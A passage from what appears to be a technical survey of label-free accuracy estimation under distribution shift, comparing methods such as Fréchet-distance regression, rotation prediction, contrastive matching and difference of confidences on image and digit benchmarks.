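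Five datasets are very few for comparing methods. The three photograph accuracies lie within about seven points of each other, and someone who guessed their average, 89.5 per cent, for all three would have an RMSE of 3.00, compared with the neural network's 3.04. Making that guess would require labels, but its low error shows that the photographs are a weak test of whether a method can tell an easy dataset from a hard one. The ImageNet result is also weaker evidence because the classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so these images were less new to it than the others. The digits are a harder test because their two accuracies are 39 points apart, and the neural network's success on them is more convincing.

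### Far away but easy

Caltech's pictures tend to show one prominent object against a plain background, so they are easy to classify, and the classifier did better on them than on Pascal or ImageNet. But the photographs in COCO, the base set, show busy scenes, so Caltech's plain backgrounds put its features far from COCO's. Because the line used to estimate accuracy slopes downwards as distance grows, this large distance produced an estimate that was 13.6 points too low.

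The line's accuracy estimates put Pascal first, ImageNet second and Caltech last, the reverse of the true order. Because the line slopes downward, Caltech must have been the farthest of the three from the training data and Pascal the nearest, so accuracy rose with distance on these real photographs. Refitting the line would not have helped, because any downward slope gives the same wrong order. Three datasets could show this pattern by chance, but the correlation of −0.91 on the edited sets gave no reason to expect it.

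In Elsahar and Gallé's tagged reviews, a difference irrelevant to the task also inflated the distance. Caltech is a worse case because its plain backgrounds make the task easier. A measure of a shift's size cannot distinguish shifts that help the classifier from shifts that harm it. Guillory and colleagues also found the Fréchet distance unreliable when they retested it.

The neural network reduced the error on Caltech to four points. Deng and Zheng suggest that some of the edited sets already had plain backgrounds, large distances and high accuracy, so the network could learn to recognise such sets from the means and covariances and disregard the distance. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to remove the sets with plain backgrounds and fit the network again.

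Deng and Zheng tested both regressions on shifts that the fitting sets lacked. They made two new versions of each of the three photograph collections, using transformations such as blanking out a patch of the image, shearing it or changing its colour temperature. On these six datasets, the straight line's estimates were off by 4.8 points on average and the neural network's by 2.2. Most of the line's error came from the two Caltech versions, where its estimates were again too low, by about 13 and 7 points. The published chart shows the network off by 3.27 points on one edited version of Pascal and the line within a point on both, which contradicts Deng and Zheng's statement that the network had the smaller error on every dataset.

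### How much data the regressions need

The line has only two parameters and performed well with as few as 50 fitting sets, but the neural network needed far more. Its input contains 1 + 2d numbers, where d is the number of features: one for the distance, d for the mean vector and d for the compressed covariance matrix. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last inner layer, so the network has 4,097 inputs, about four for each fitting set. The line was also stable with fewer images in each set, while the network needed more, probably because a small sample gives a noisy mean and an even noisier covariance.

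This makes the neural network impractical for anyone who has to collect labelled datasets from the real world. Only computing time limits the number of edited datasets, so the main concern with them is whether the edits resemble the shifts that will occur when the model is used. Deng and Zheng note that, besides entirely new classes, their edits do not cover a test set of only ambiguous images or adversarial ones, which someone has altered on purpose to fool the classifier. Accuracy on such a test set could be as low as random guessing. They suggest adding such cases to the fitting sets, or using a separate detector to reject unusual data before estimating accuracy. They also doubt that a mean and a covariance would be enough for tasks such as object detection, where a model has to find several objects in each image.

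### Richer descriptions of a dataset

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a Gaussian cloud completely, but the features of a classifier form clusters, roughly one for each class. Two datasets can have the same overall mean while their clusters lie in quite different places. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*, therefore give the regression network a much more detailed description, with three parts:

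- a histogram of each feature's values, usually with about 30 bins;
- the centres of K clusters, where K is the number of classes;
- a sample of feature vectors, usually 100, chosen to cover the edges of the cloud. The procedure starts from a random vector and keeps adding the one farthest from those already chosen.

For a classifier with ten classes, this comes to about 140 numbers per feature. The histograms describe each feature separately, so they lose the correlations between features, which the other two parts partly recover.

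The study's main contribution may be its test data. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and collected 20 new test sets from the photo site Flickr, one for each year from 2001 to 2020. For digits, they collected five sets from the picture agency Shutterstock. They also made edited test sets, using transformations absent from the 800 fitting sets for each task. The table shows RMSE in percentage points, with the number of test sets in brackets.

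| Description of the dataset | CIFAR, edited (30) | CIFAR, Flickr (20) | Digits, edited (30) | Digits, Shutterstock (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 1.94 | 7.66 | 3.30 | 11.91 |
| Fréchet distance, mean and variance | 1.83 | 7.63 | 3.04 | 11.79 |
| Average confidence | 1.54 | 7.41 | 1.90 | 11.04 |
| Semi-structured description | 1.28 | 7.02 | 1.87 | 9.52 |

The semi-structured description has the lowest error in every column, but error varies far more between columns than between rows. Every method is several times worse on the collected images than on the edited ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the fitting sets, which are also made of edited images and so resemble the edited test sets even when the transformations differ. If that is right, a better description of the dataset can reduce the error only to a limited extent. On the Flickr images, replacing one number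 with thousands lowered the error by 0.6 points, and average confidence, which is also a single number, achieved 0.25 of that.

The neural network's large advantage over the linear fit in Deng and Zheng's experiment also shrinks on these datasets. Adding the mean and variance to the Fréchet distance improved the estimates by only 0.03 points on the Flickr images and 0.12 on the Shutterstock digits. The earlier advantage came mostly from USPS and Caltech, where the linear fit happened to do badly.

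### The effect of making new fitting sets

Entrants in a contest at the 2023 CVPR computer vision conference had to estimate the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 classifiers on 100 unlabelled test sets. The organisers used Deng and Zheng's recipe to make 1,000 fitting sets for the entrants. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the entry that came second. It uses k-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres, to sort the base features into ten clusters and the target features into another ten. It then computes the Fréchet distance between the two sets of centres instead of the full sets of features. Each centre counts equally, however many images belong to it, so this version should react less to a change in how common the classes are.

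As a check, Miao and colleagues generated another 1,000 fitting sets in the same way and repeated the comparison. The table gives RMSE for one of the classifiers on real Flickr images, on artificially corrupted images, and on all the validation data.

| Discrepancy | Fitting sets | Flickr | Corrupted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | supplied | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Fréchet distance | regenerated | 8.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
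| Distance between cluster centres | supplied | 3.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Distance between cluster centres | regenerated | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Confidence score | supplied | 2.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Confidence score | regenerated | 2.6 | 9.9 | 7.1 |

The plain Fréchet distance has the lowest overall error with the supplied sets, and the cluster version has the lowest with the regenerated sets. Miao and colleagues conclude that their method is the more robust. The more worrying result is that the plain distance's error on the Flickr images rose from 4.7 to 8.3, although the classifier, the test images and the recipe for the edits stayed the same. A user who generates only one collection of fitting sets cannot see this instability. Generating several collections and comparing the estimates would reveal it, and would take only more computing time.

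The confidence score hardly changed with different fitting sets. It was the most accurate of these three measures on Flickr photographs and the least accurate on corrupted images, where the Fréchet distance was best. An overall ranking of the methods therefore depends on the mix of shifts in the validation data.

The choice of regression made a large difference as well. On the plain distance, a straight line gave an overall error of 5.0 for this classifier, and a standard neural network gave 19.5. Deng and Zheng's network probably owed its success to the extra inputs, then, and not to its ability to fit a curve. (Miao and colleagues used a ready-made network from a software library, which may have suited the data badly.)

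Averaging the methods helps because they fail on different datasets. The plain average of five estimators had an error of 3.6 on the same validation data, lower than that of any single estimator, and dropping the estimators that disagreed most with the rest reduced it to 2.9. The contest entry, which combined several estimators in this way for both classifiers, had an error of 6.9 on the hidden test sets, against 10.7 for the organisers' best baseline. The error may have been higher than on the validation data because the hidden sets were harder. Some of the improvement from dropping estimators may also not carry over, because the procedure uses a centre chosen by eye and a cut-off that can be tuned on the validation data.

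### One regression for many models

Fitting a new regression for every classifier takes a lot of work if an organisation assesses new models every month. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) try to share most of the fitting between models. Their system, MetaEvaluator, describes a shift using the Fréchet distance and two other distances. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far images lie from the base mean relative to the spread of the base data in that direction, which makes it sensitive to rare images. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of features onto many lines and compares the two distributions along each line.

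A small neural network turns these measures into an accuracy estimate. It also takes a "context vector", a short list of numbers specific to each model that works much like a separate slope and intercept for each classifier. Training on a pool of reference models alternates between adjusting each model's context vector and adjusting the weights that all models share. For a new model, the shared weights stay fixed and only a new context vector is fitted, which takes about three steps. This fitting uses the new model's accuracies on some labelled sets, so only the target data can be unlabelled.

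Pham and colleagues also replaced the simple edits with model-generated ones. A language-and-vision model proposes changes to lighting, materials, camera, background or weather, and a diffusion model redraws the picture. A final check discards images that no longer match their label. They produced about 2.5 million images this way, along with 3.4 million examples for models that translate questions into database queries, for an estimated total of $946.

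On five image classifiers outside the reference pool, MetaEvaluator's mean absolute error was 3.8 points, against 11.8 for Deng and Zheng's method and 16.6 for difference of confidences. On five language models that write database queries, the errors were 3.7, 12.0 and 15.9 points. Simply averaging the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave an error of about 10 points on both tasks, so the improvement does not come from the new fitting sets alone.

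These are large gains, and no independent group seems to have reproduced them yet. The seed images come from well-known benchmarks, so the fitting sets may resemble the test data more closely than a company's own pictures would. The results table also contains at least one mistake. It lists an average error of 11.30 for a rival method based on ensembles, but the five entries average 10.10.

MetaEvaluator also had an error of 4.7 points on five language models that it could access only through their text output, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate language model, BERT, encoded that text to produce the features. The method defines a shift as the difference between a model's outputs on its original training data and on the target. Nobody outside OpenAI has GPT-5.1's training data, so an outside user would have to choose another dataset as the base, and the estimate would depend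 on that choice.

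## Rotation prediction as a stand-in for accuracy

Distance alone can mislead, since Caltech's photographs were far from the base data and still easy to classify. Another approach is to test the network on an extra task whose correct answers are known without manual labelling, and to infer its accuracy on the main task from the result. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, use rotation prediction as the extra task. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the angle. Because they chose the angle, they know the correct answer even for images with no class label.

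### One network with two outputs

Deng and colleagues start with an ordinary image classifier and add one layer. The usual last layer computes class probabilities p from an image's features, and the added layer computes probabilities q for the four rotations. Both layers share the rest of the network, called the backbone. For an image x of class y, training minimises

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) \; - \; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0, 90, 180, 270\}} \log q(r \mid R_r x)$$

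where R_r x is the image turned by r degrees. Each logarithm is a penalty that grows as the probability of the right answer falls: a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. The class term uses only the upright image, while the rotation term averages over all four copies. Both terms adjust the backbone, so the two tasks come to rely on the same features.

Rotation accuracy is the share of turned copies whose rotation the network predicts correctly. On each fitting set, Deng and colleagues record this and the class accuracy, and then fit the line

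class accuracy = w1 · (rotation accuracy) + w0.

To estimate class accuracy on the target data, the user rotates every image four ways, computes the rotation accuracy and uses the fitted line to convert it to class accuracy. This is the regression method with the drop in rotation accuracy as the discrepancy. The user needs only the network and the line's coefficients, w1 and w0, so the developer does not have to share any base images or statistics about them.

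They fit the line with the Huber loss instead of least squares. For a residual e, the vertical distance from a point to the line, the loss is

$$H(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta \\ \delta|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With δ = 1, a residual of 4 adds 3.5 to the loss, compared with 8 if the squared loss applied throughout, so a few unusual datasets affect the fitted line less.

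### Correlations on edited images

Deng and colleagues used 500 shifted sets for CIFAR-10 and another 500 for the 12-class COCO task. In each case, 75 sets came from 15 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They made the other 425 by applying three randomly chosen edits at random strength. The correlation between rotation accuracy and class accuracy was 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on COCO. As a share of the spread in class accuracy, the typical distance from a least-squares line therefore more than doubles, from about 21 per cent on CIFAR-10 to about 47 per cent on COCO.

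The correlation stayed high across different networks and with more classes. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.975 to 0.990 across five networks. It was 0.91 to 0.95 for three networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 0.92 for two networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Deng and colleagues expect the correlation to stay high even with 10,000 classes, but they did not test this.

Each network still needs its own line relating rotation accuracy to class accuracy. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, VGG-11 predicted 91.3 per cent of rotations correctly and ResNet-26 only 87.8 per cent, yet ResNet-26 had slightly higher class accuracy. Across all five networks, the correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.04, so rotation accuracy would not help in choosing between them.

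### Estimates on real images

The table shows the true and estimated class accuracies in per cent. For comparison, it includes Deng and Zheng's confidence thresholds and a variant that counts a prediction as correct if its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is below a threshold.

| Dataset | True accuracy | Rotation | Confidence > 0.8 | Confidence > 0.9 | Entropy < 0.2 | Entropy < 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
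| SVHN | 23.06 | 24.84 | 33.64 | 22.07 | 26.63 | 40.35 |
| USPS | 65.52 | 53.10 | 44.34 | 30.39 | 33.23 | 46.87 |
| RMSE, digits | | 8.87 | 16.74 | 24.85 | 22.97 | 17.98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.15 | 91.89 | 91.15 | 86.85 | 89.20 | 93.80 |
| Caltech | 92.61 | 90.70 | 89.36 | 84.30 | 86.80 | 92.49 |
| Pascal | 86.43 | 89.29 | 83.98 | 78.00 | 80.14 | 86.21 |
| ImageNet | 87.83 | 90.98 | 85.17 | 79.83 | 82.50 | 88.50 |
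| RMSE, photographs | | 2.68 | 2.81 | 8.25 | 5.82 | 0.41 |

Rotation prediction clearly gave the best estimates on digits, although its estimate for USPS was more than 12 points too low. On CIFAR-10.1, three of the four thresholds came closer than rotation prediction did. An entropy threshold of 0.3 was almost exact on the photographs but the worst choice on CIFAR-10.1, so the best threshold again varied from task to task.

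The estimate for CIFAR-10.1 is worse than it looks. The dataset's 2,000 images come from a careful repeat of the procedure that produced CIFAR-10, and people see no difference between the two collections. The network scored about 94.75 per cent on CIFAR-10's test images and 6.6 points lower on CIFAR-10.1, but the line predicted a drop of only 2.9 points. Whatever makes the CIFAR-10.1 images harder to classify evidently did not make their rotation as much harder to predict.

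The error of 2.68 on photographs is no better than the 2.65 from guessing the average of the three true accuracies for every set. The estimates rank ImageNet above Caltech and span only 1.7 points, while the true accuracies span 6.2. However, the estimate for Caltech was only 1.9 points too low, far closer than the Fréchet line's estimate for a similar classifier.

Deng and colleagues found similar errors in further tests. The average error was 3.07 points on four more collections with natural shifts. When they altered the photograph sets with edits they had not used in the fitting sets, the error ranged from 0.01 points on one version of Caltech to 6.35 on one version of Pascal. They suggest that a few labelled target images could help correct the fitted line.

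Other groups found larger errors on photographs collected from the web. Sun and colleagues reran the method on their own test sets and got an RMSE of 2.0 on edited CIFAR images but 8.5 on Flickr photographs. On digits, the RMSE was 2.7 for edited images and 11.5 for images from Shutterstock. Rotation prediction did slightly better than the Fréchet distance on digits and slightly worse on photographs, and a regression on average confidence did better than rotation prediction on all four groups of images. In Miao and colleagues' comparison, rotation prediction had an error of 7.8 on Flickr photographs, against 2.7 for confidence.

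### What has to hold for the line to work

Rotation accuracy can rise or fall under a shift, whereas a distance from the original data can only increase. Caltech's single prominent objects are probably easier both to orient and to name, which would explain why rotation prediction avoided the Fréchet distance's large error. But the method depends on a shift affecting both tasks in the same proportion as the edits did. If w1 is 1.2, each point of rotation accuracy lost on the target must come with a loss of 1.2 points of class accuracy.

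Deng and colleagues explain the correlation by the shared backbone, since a shift that makes its features unsuitable lowers accuracy on both tasks. Sharing features makes a joint drop likely but does not guarantee it, because each output layer can use different parts of the feature vector. On chest X-rays, for instance, the ribs and heart would show which way up the picture is even where blur has hidden a faint sign of pneumonia. Rotation accuracy would then stay near 100 per cent while the diagnoses got worse.

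*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) provides some evidence on when performance on the two tasks changes together. Its method briefly trains a network to predict the rotation of unlabelled test images, to try to improve its class predictions. This worked better where the gradients of the two losses were more closely aligned, meaning that the same change to the backbone would reduce both. Across 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, the correlation between alignment and improvement was 0.93. The result concerns training rather than estimation, and alignment cannot serve as a safety check because computing the gradient of the class loss requires labels.

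*Improving Self-supervised Learning for Out-of-distribution Task via Auxiliary Classifier* (2022) raises rotation accuracy in order to raise class accuracy. Training of this kind would also invalidate the fitted line, because the two accuracies may not rise in the ratio given by the old slope. A network trained this way therefore needs a new fit.

### Objects with no right way up

Deng and colleagues name balls and aeroplanes as cases where the method would fail, because even a person often can't tell which way up the picture is. Suppose 10 per cent of the base images show balls on plain backgrounds and 90 per cent show objects with an obvious top. Suppose the network classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly, and predicts 92 per cent of rotations correctly for the objects with an obvious top. A ball looks the same in all four positions, so the network predicts the same rotation each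 time and is right once in four. Rotation accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.853.

A sports shop now uses the network on photographs of which 60 per cent are balls. Class accuracy is still 90 per cent, but rotation accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.518. With a slope of 1, the line predicts a class accuracy of about 56 per cent, which is 34 points too low. Only the proportions of the classes have changed, so the edited sets, which contain no label shift, could not have revealed the problem. The same error can occur with digits, because a 0 looks much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.

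The rotation task can also be too easy. *Test-Time Training* reports no improvement from its method on video frames of aeroplanes, most of which had black margins on two sides. The margins partly reveal the rotation, whatever the picture shows. On such frames, rotation accuracy could stay high while class accuracy fell, making the estimate of class accuracy too high. The paper concludes that the extra task has to be "both well defined and non-trivial".

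### The cost of training for the purpose

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) groups rotation prediction with other methods that estimate accuracy through an auxiliary task and require changes to the main model. A hospital that bought a classifier would need the developer to retrain it, and the estimate would apply to the retrained version. On ImageNet, Guillory and colleagues tested a variant that leaves the model's features fixed.

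Retraining does not have to make the classifier worse. On CIFAR-10, adding the rotation task changed the class accuracy of three networks by at most 0.2 points. Using jigsaw puzzles instead, where the network has to work out how pieces of the image were shuffled, also gave correlations above 0.95 but lowered class accuracy by about two points. Colouring in grey pictures made training unstable, because the network loses the colour information it needs to recognise objects.

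### Matching an image with its altered copy

*CAME* replaces rotation with contrastive learning. It crops and recolours each image at random, and the network has to match the image with its altered copy among the others in the batch. Contrastive accuracy is the share of images the network matches correctly. Training minimises the class loss plus λ times a contrastive loss, which is small when an image's features lie close to those of its copy and far from those of other images. The estimate again comes from a straight line, fitted to 400 edited sets.

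This task still makes sense for a ball, whose marks and colours may distinguish it from other balls. But matching gets harder when the images in a batch resemble each other, so a target set full of near-identical products could have low contrastive accuracy even if the network classified every one correctly.

The paper supports the method with a theorem. If f* is the network that minimises the contrastive loss L_NCE, K is the number of classes and M is the number of other images to tell apart, then

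$$L_{NCE}(f^*) - O(M^{-1/2}) \;\le\; L_{CE}(f^*) + \log\frac{M}{K} \;\le\; L_{NCE}(f^*) + O(M^{-1/2})$$

Here L_CE is an averaged form of the class loss. The class loss therefore lies in a band around the contrastive loss, and the band narrows as M grows. But the theorem concerns losses rather than accuracies, and it applies to a network that minimises the contrastive loss. A network trained on base data will not generally minimise that loss on shifted data. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

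The errors in those experiments are far smaller than those Deng and colleagues found for rotation. The table gives errors in percentage points and each network's true accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | True accuracy, rotation network | Error, rotation | True accuracy, CAME network | Error, CAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 23.06 | 1.78 | 23.42 | 0.52 |
| USPS | 65.52 | 12.42 | 88.64 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.15 | 3.74 | 80.80 | 0.49 |
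| Caltech | 92.61 | 1.91 | 96.08 | 0.80 |
| Pascal | 86.43 | 2.86 | 85.04 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 87.83 | 3.15 | 82.66 | 0.81 |

The two methods were estimating the accuracy of different networks, whose true accuracies on USPS are 23 points apart. On CIFAR-10.1 both papers used the same architecture, but CAME's network was seven points less accurate. *CAME* states that the added task does not degrade the classifier. These figures leave that in doubt, although other differences in training could explain them.

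The small errors are also surprising given how loosely the edited sets fit the line. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was about 0.95, lower than rotation's 0.977, and it fell to 0.87 with another random seed. With four other networks it was between 0.82 and 0.86, yet the error on CIFAR-10.1 never exceeded 1.2 points. The weight λ had a larger effect, with an error of 0.49 at λ = 0.001 and 2.87 at λ = 0.1. The main results use the error at 0.001, the lowest of the four values tried, but a user without target labels could not choose λ by its error. The method also requires joint training, so the paper describes it as "not a plug-and-play solution".

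### Rotating images without retraining

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compare a classifier's predictions on an image and on a rotated copy, which requires no extra layer. Their score, effective invariance, is √(p · p′) if the classifier predicts the same class for both, with confidences p and p′, and 0 if the classes differ. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the same class give 0.6. They average the score over all images and over rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

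They computed this score for six existing ImageNet classifiers on artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images. For each classifier, the score's correlation with accuracy across these datasets was above 0.90. They did not estimate accuracies from a fitted line, and this part of the study included no natural shifts, where rotation prediction had its largest errors.

Using confidence as well as agreement seems to help. Deng and colleagues also compared 150 classifiers on one dataset at a time, and the score tracked accuracy on shifted images better than agreement or average confidence did alone. A plain distance between the two lists of probabilities did badly on hard images, because the probabilities for those images are often nearly even, so the two lists look alike even when the predicted classes differ.

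Balls cause the opposite error. A turned ball looks the same, so the classifier repeats its prediction whether or not it is right, and the score is just its confidence. A shop full of balls would therefore tend to get too high an estimate. Deng and colleagues point out that some networks' design makes their predictions insensitive to rotation, and that these networks' scores may follow accuracy quite differently. They suggest removing the colour from the images instead of turning them, which also gave strong correlations on the corrupted sets.

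## Difference of confidences on ImageNet

A classifier outputs a confidence with every prediction, so a measure based on confidence needs no extra task, no retraining and no altered copies of the images. Guillory and colleagues compared such measures with the Fréchet distance, rotation prediction and others on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In their main experiment, they fitted each regression on artificially corrupted images and tested it on natural shifts. Developers are in the same position if they can blur or darken pictures but have no labelled ones from where customers will use the model.

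### Average confidence and its difference

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the target data, which needs no fitting sets or base data. It is sound only while the model is calibrated. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, points out that calibration is only assumed between recalibrations and that the guarantee does not hold through drift. On shifted images, confidence usually falls less than accuracy, so the estimate is too high.

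Guillory and colleagues therefore look at how much average confidence changes between the base data (AC_B) and the target data (AC_T):

$$DoC = AC_B - AC_T$$

The difference of confidences (DoC) is the same measure as Elsahar and Gallé's CONF, though Guillory and colleagues do not cite them. They turn it into an accuracy estimate in two ways. DoC-Feat takes DoC itself as the accuracy gap, without regression. This is equivalent to measuring the model's overconfidence on base data and subtracting it from average confidence on the target, so it is exact if the model is equally overconfident on both. The second method, which they also call DoC, puts the difference into the usual regression, gap = w1·DoC + w0. A slope above 1 allows for overconfidence that grows with the shift.

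Take an invented model with a base accuracy of 76 per cent and an average confidence of 0.80 on base data and 0.68 on the target. DoC is 0.12. The estimates of target accuracy are:

- 68 per cent from average confidence alone;
- 76 − 12 = 64 per cent from DoC-Feat;
- 76 − 1.5 × 12 = 58 per cent from a regression with a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of zero.

The estimates differ by up to ten points although they all use the same target confidence, and only labels could show which is right.

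Another variant replaces confidence with entropy, which for one image is −Σ p_k log p_k over the classes k. The difference of entropies, DoE, is average entropy on the base data minus average entropy on the target. It is normally negative under a harmful shift, because a less certain model has higher entropy, so the regression fits a negative slope. Entropy depends on all the probabilities, while confidence depends only on the largest. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95, but the confidence is 0.6 in both cases. The extra information turned out to be a disadvantage. With 1,000 classes, much of the entropy can depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability over unlikely classes.

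Some of the test sets contain only part of ImageNet's classes. If K is the set of shared classes, B′ the base images that belong to them and F_k(x) the probability the model gives to class k, then average confidence on base data becomes

$$AC_B = \frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{x \in B'} \max_{k \in K} F_k(x)$$

and the target average uses the same maximum. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a class that the target lacks and 0.3 to the likeliest shared class. Its confidence is then 0.3. The formula as printed doesn't rescale the shared probabilities so that they sum to 1, which lowers average confidence on both datasets. The effect partly cancels in DoC but not in average confidence alone. The restriction also requires the user to know which classes the target contains. For a public test set this is no trouble, but someone with a folder of unlabelled photographs may not know.

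The idea had a mixed record on images before 2021. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) tested Elsahar and Gallé's confidence score on classifiers trained only on base data. The score's estimates of the error rate were off by an average of 40.6 percentage points for digits and 10.6 for objects, and they correlated with the true error rates at 0.10 and 0.55. An error of 40 points would arise if the classifiers stayed confident about digits they misread. The paper's own method, which compares the classifier with a second one trained to ignore the difference between domains, was off by 7.3 points for digits and 3.4 for objects.

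### Twelve networks and four groups of shifts

Guillory and colleagues tested twelve networks: AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets of increasing depth, two variants of the ResNet design (ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101) and three networks whose training images had been through heavy alteration. The last three used methods called AugMix, DeepAugment and both together. The shifts came in four groups:

- **Noise and weather.** Eleven corruptions from ImageNet-C, a standard set of damaged ImageNet pictures: three kinds of noise, four of weather or brightness, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression and pixelation.
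- **Blur.** Eight more corruptions from ImageNet-C, of which five are blurs. The others are speckle, spatter and saturation.
- **Natural shifts.** Six test sets. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection that covers all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has video images from 30 classes. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition contain sketches and other depictions instead of ordinary photographs.
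- **ImageNet-A.** Unedited photographs that its makers collected specifically to make ImageNet classifiers fail.

Each corruption comes at five intensities. The average accuracy gap over the twelve networks was 33 points on the corruptions, 23 on the natural shifts and 87 on ImageNet-A.

Guillory and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each network. They grouped shifts they knew to be similar and never fitted and tested on the same group, so that a measure could not do well merely because the regression had been fitted on the same kind of damage. The separation is imperfect because speckle, a kind of noise, is in the blur group. It is still stricter than in Deng and Zheng's tests on edited images, where the new edits came from a set similar to the one used for fitting.

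They compared the confidence measures with four others, all computed from the last inner layer. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a family of distances, and the version here is the plainest one. If h(x) is the feature vector of image x, B′ the base images and T′ the target images, both restricted to the shared classes, then

$$MMD = \left\lVert \frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{x \in B'} h(x) - \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{x \in T'} h(x) \right\rVert$$

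Unlike the Fréchet distance, this compares only the average feature vectors.

For the discriminator measures, they trained a linear domain classifier on the features, as in PAD*. They used 40 per cent of the images for training, another 10 per cent for tuning and the remaining half for scoring. The two scores are the proxy A-distance, on the scale that runs to 2, and the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random target image as more target-like than a random base image. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the datasets apart, and 1 means it separates them completely.

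The rotation measure also used a linear model on fixed features, so the results do not test the joint training that Deng, Gould and Zheng used.

### From corruptions to natural shifts

The table gives mean absolute errors from the paper's supplement, in percentage points and averaged over networks. The top three rows use no regression, while the other measures use lines fitted on the noise and weather group.

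| Measure | Blur group | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no gap | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| DoC-Feat | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| DoE | 4.5 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Rotation | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| Discriminator AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |

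Nearly every method works on unfamiliar corruptions. DoC and the Fréchet distance tie, and the discriminator's AUC is less than half a point behind, so these results alone give no reason to prefer one over the others.

On natural shifts the same fitted lines give very different results. DoC's error rises by about one point, the Fréchet distance's triples and the AUC's grows fivefold. The proxy A-distance does worse than assuming that accuracy hasn't changed at all. Only DoC, DoC-Feat and DoE beat average confidence, which needs no labelled shifted data. Anyone who built a set of corrupted images and fitted a line to the Fréchet distance would have got a worse estimate for the trouble. (Temperature scaling did not help either. Guillory and colleagues include it among their ten approaches, and they report that only their own three beat plain average confidence.)

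The main text gives the error of average confidence on natural shifts as 9.2 points, but the supplement gives 8.7. The paper's headline claim, that DoC cuts this error by about 46 per cent, uses 9.2. With 8.7 the reduction is about 43 per cent, which changes none of the conclusions. The difference may be a copying error, since 9.2 is the supplement's figure for average confidence on the noise and weather group.

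DoC's error, 5.0 points on average, also varies widely between datasets. Average confidence was within five points on the video images and on one version of ImageNet-V2, but its errors were much larger on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition. DoC roughly halved the error on every dataset, but its errors on these two were still larger than those of average confidence on any of the other four. Four of the six test sets contain ordinary photographs, and three of those come from a single collection effort, so the overall average is weak evidence of how well DoC works on shifts as large as the one from photographs to drawings.

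The choice of corruptions matters too. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on the blur group instead, DoC's error on natural shifts was 6.6 points, against 7.2 for DoC-Feat. Making and labelling the fitting sets therefore reduced the error by only 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the noise and weather group. A user without labelled target data can't tell in advance which group will work better. DoC was nevertheless the most accurate measure on natural shifts with either group, and the Fréchet distance, at 12.6 points, was again worse than average confidence.

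On natural shifts, the confidence measures predicted too small a gap for nearly every combination of network and dataset, and the errors tended to be larger where the true gap was larger. The accuracy gap apparently grows faster per point of lost confidence on natural shifts than on corruptions. If a hospital used a line fitted on corrupted X-rays to estimate the gap under a natural shift, the true gap would probably be larger than the estimate.

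Replacing the straight line with a three-layer neural network gave similar results. DoC was still the best measure on natural shifts, which suggests that the other measures do worse because of what they measure, not because a straight line fits them poorly.

Guillory and colleagues also compared DoC with an ensemble that averaged the predictions of five ResNets. An earlier large comparison had found that ensembles were the best calibrated under shift. A single ResNet-101 with DoC gave better accuracy estimates than the ensemble, with about the compute needed to run one network. Applying DoC to the ensemble improved its estimates too.

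### Photographs chosen to fool a classifier

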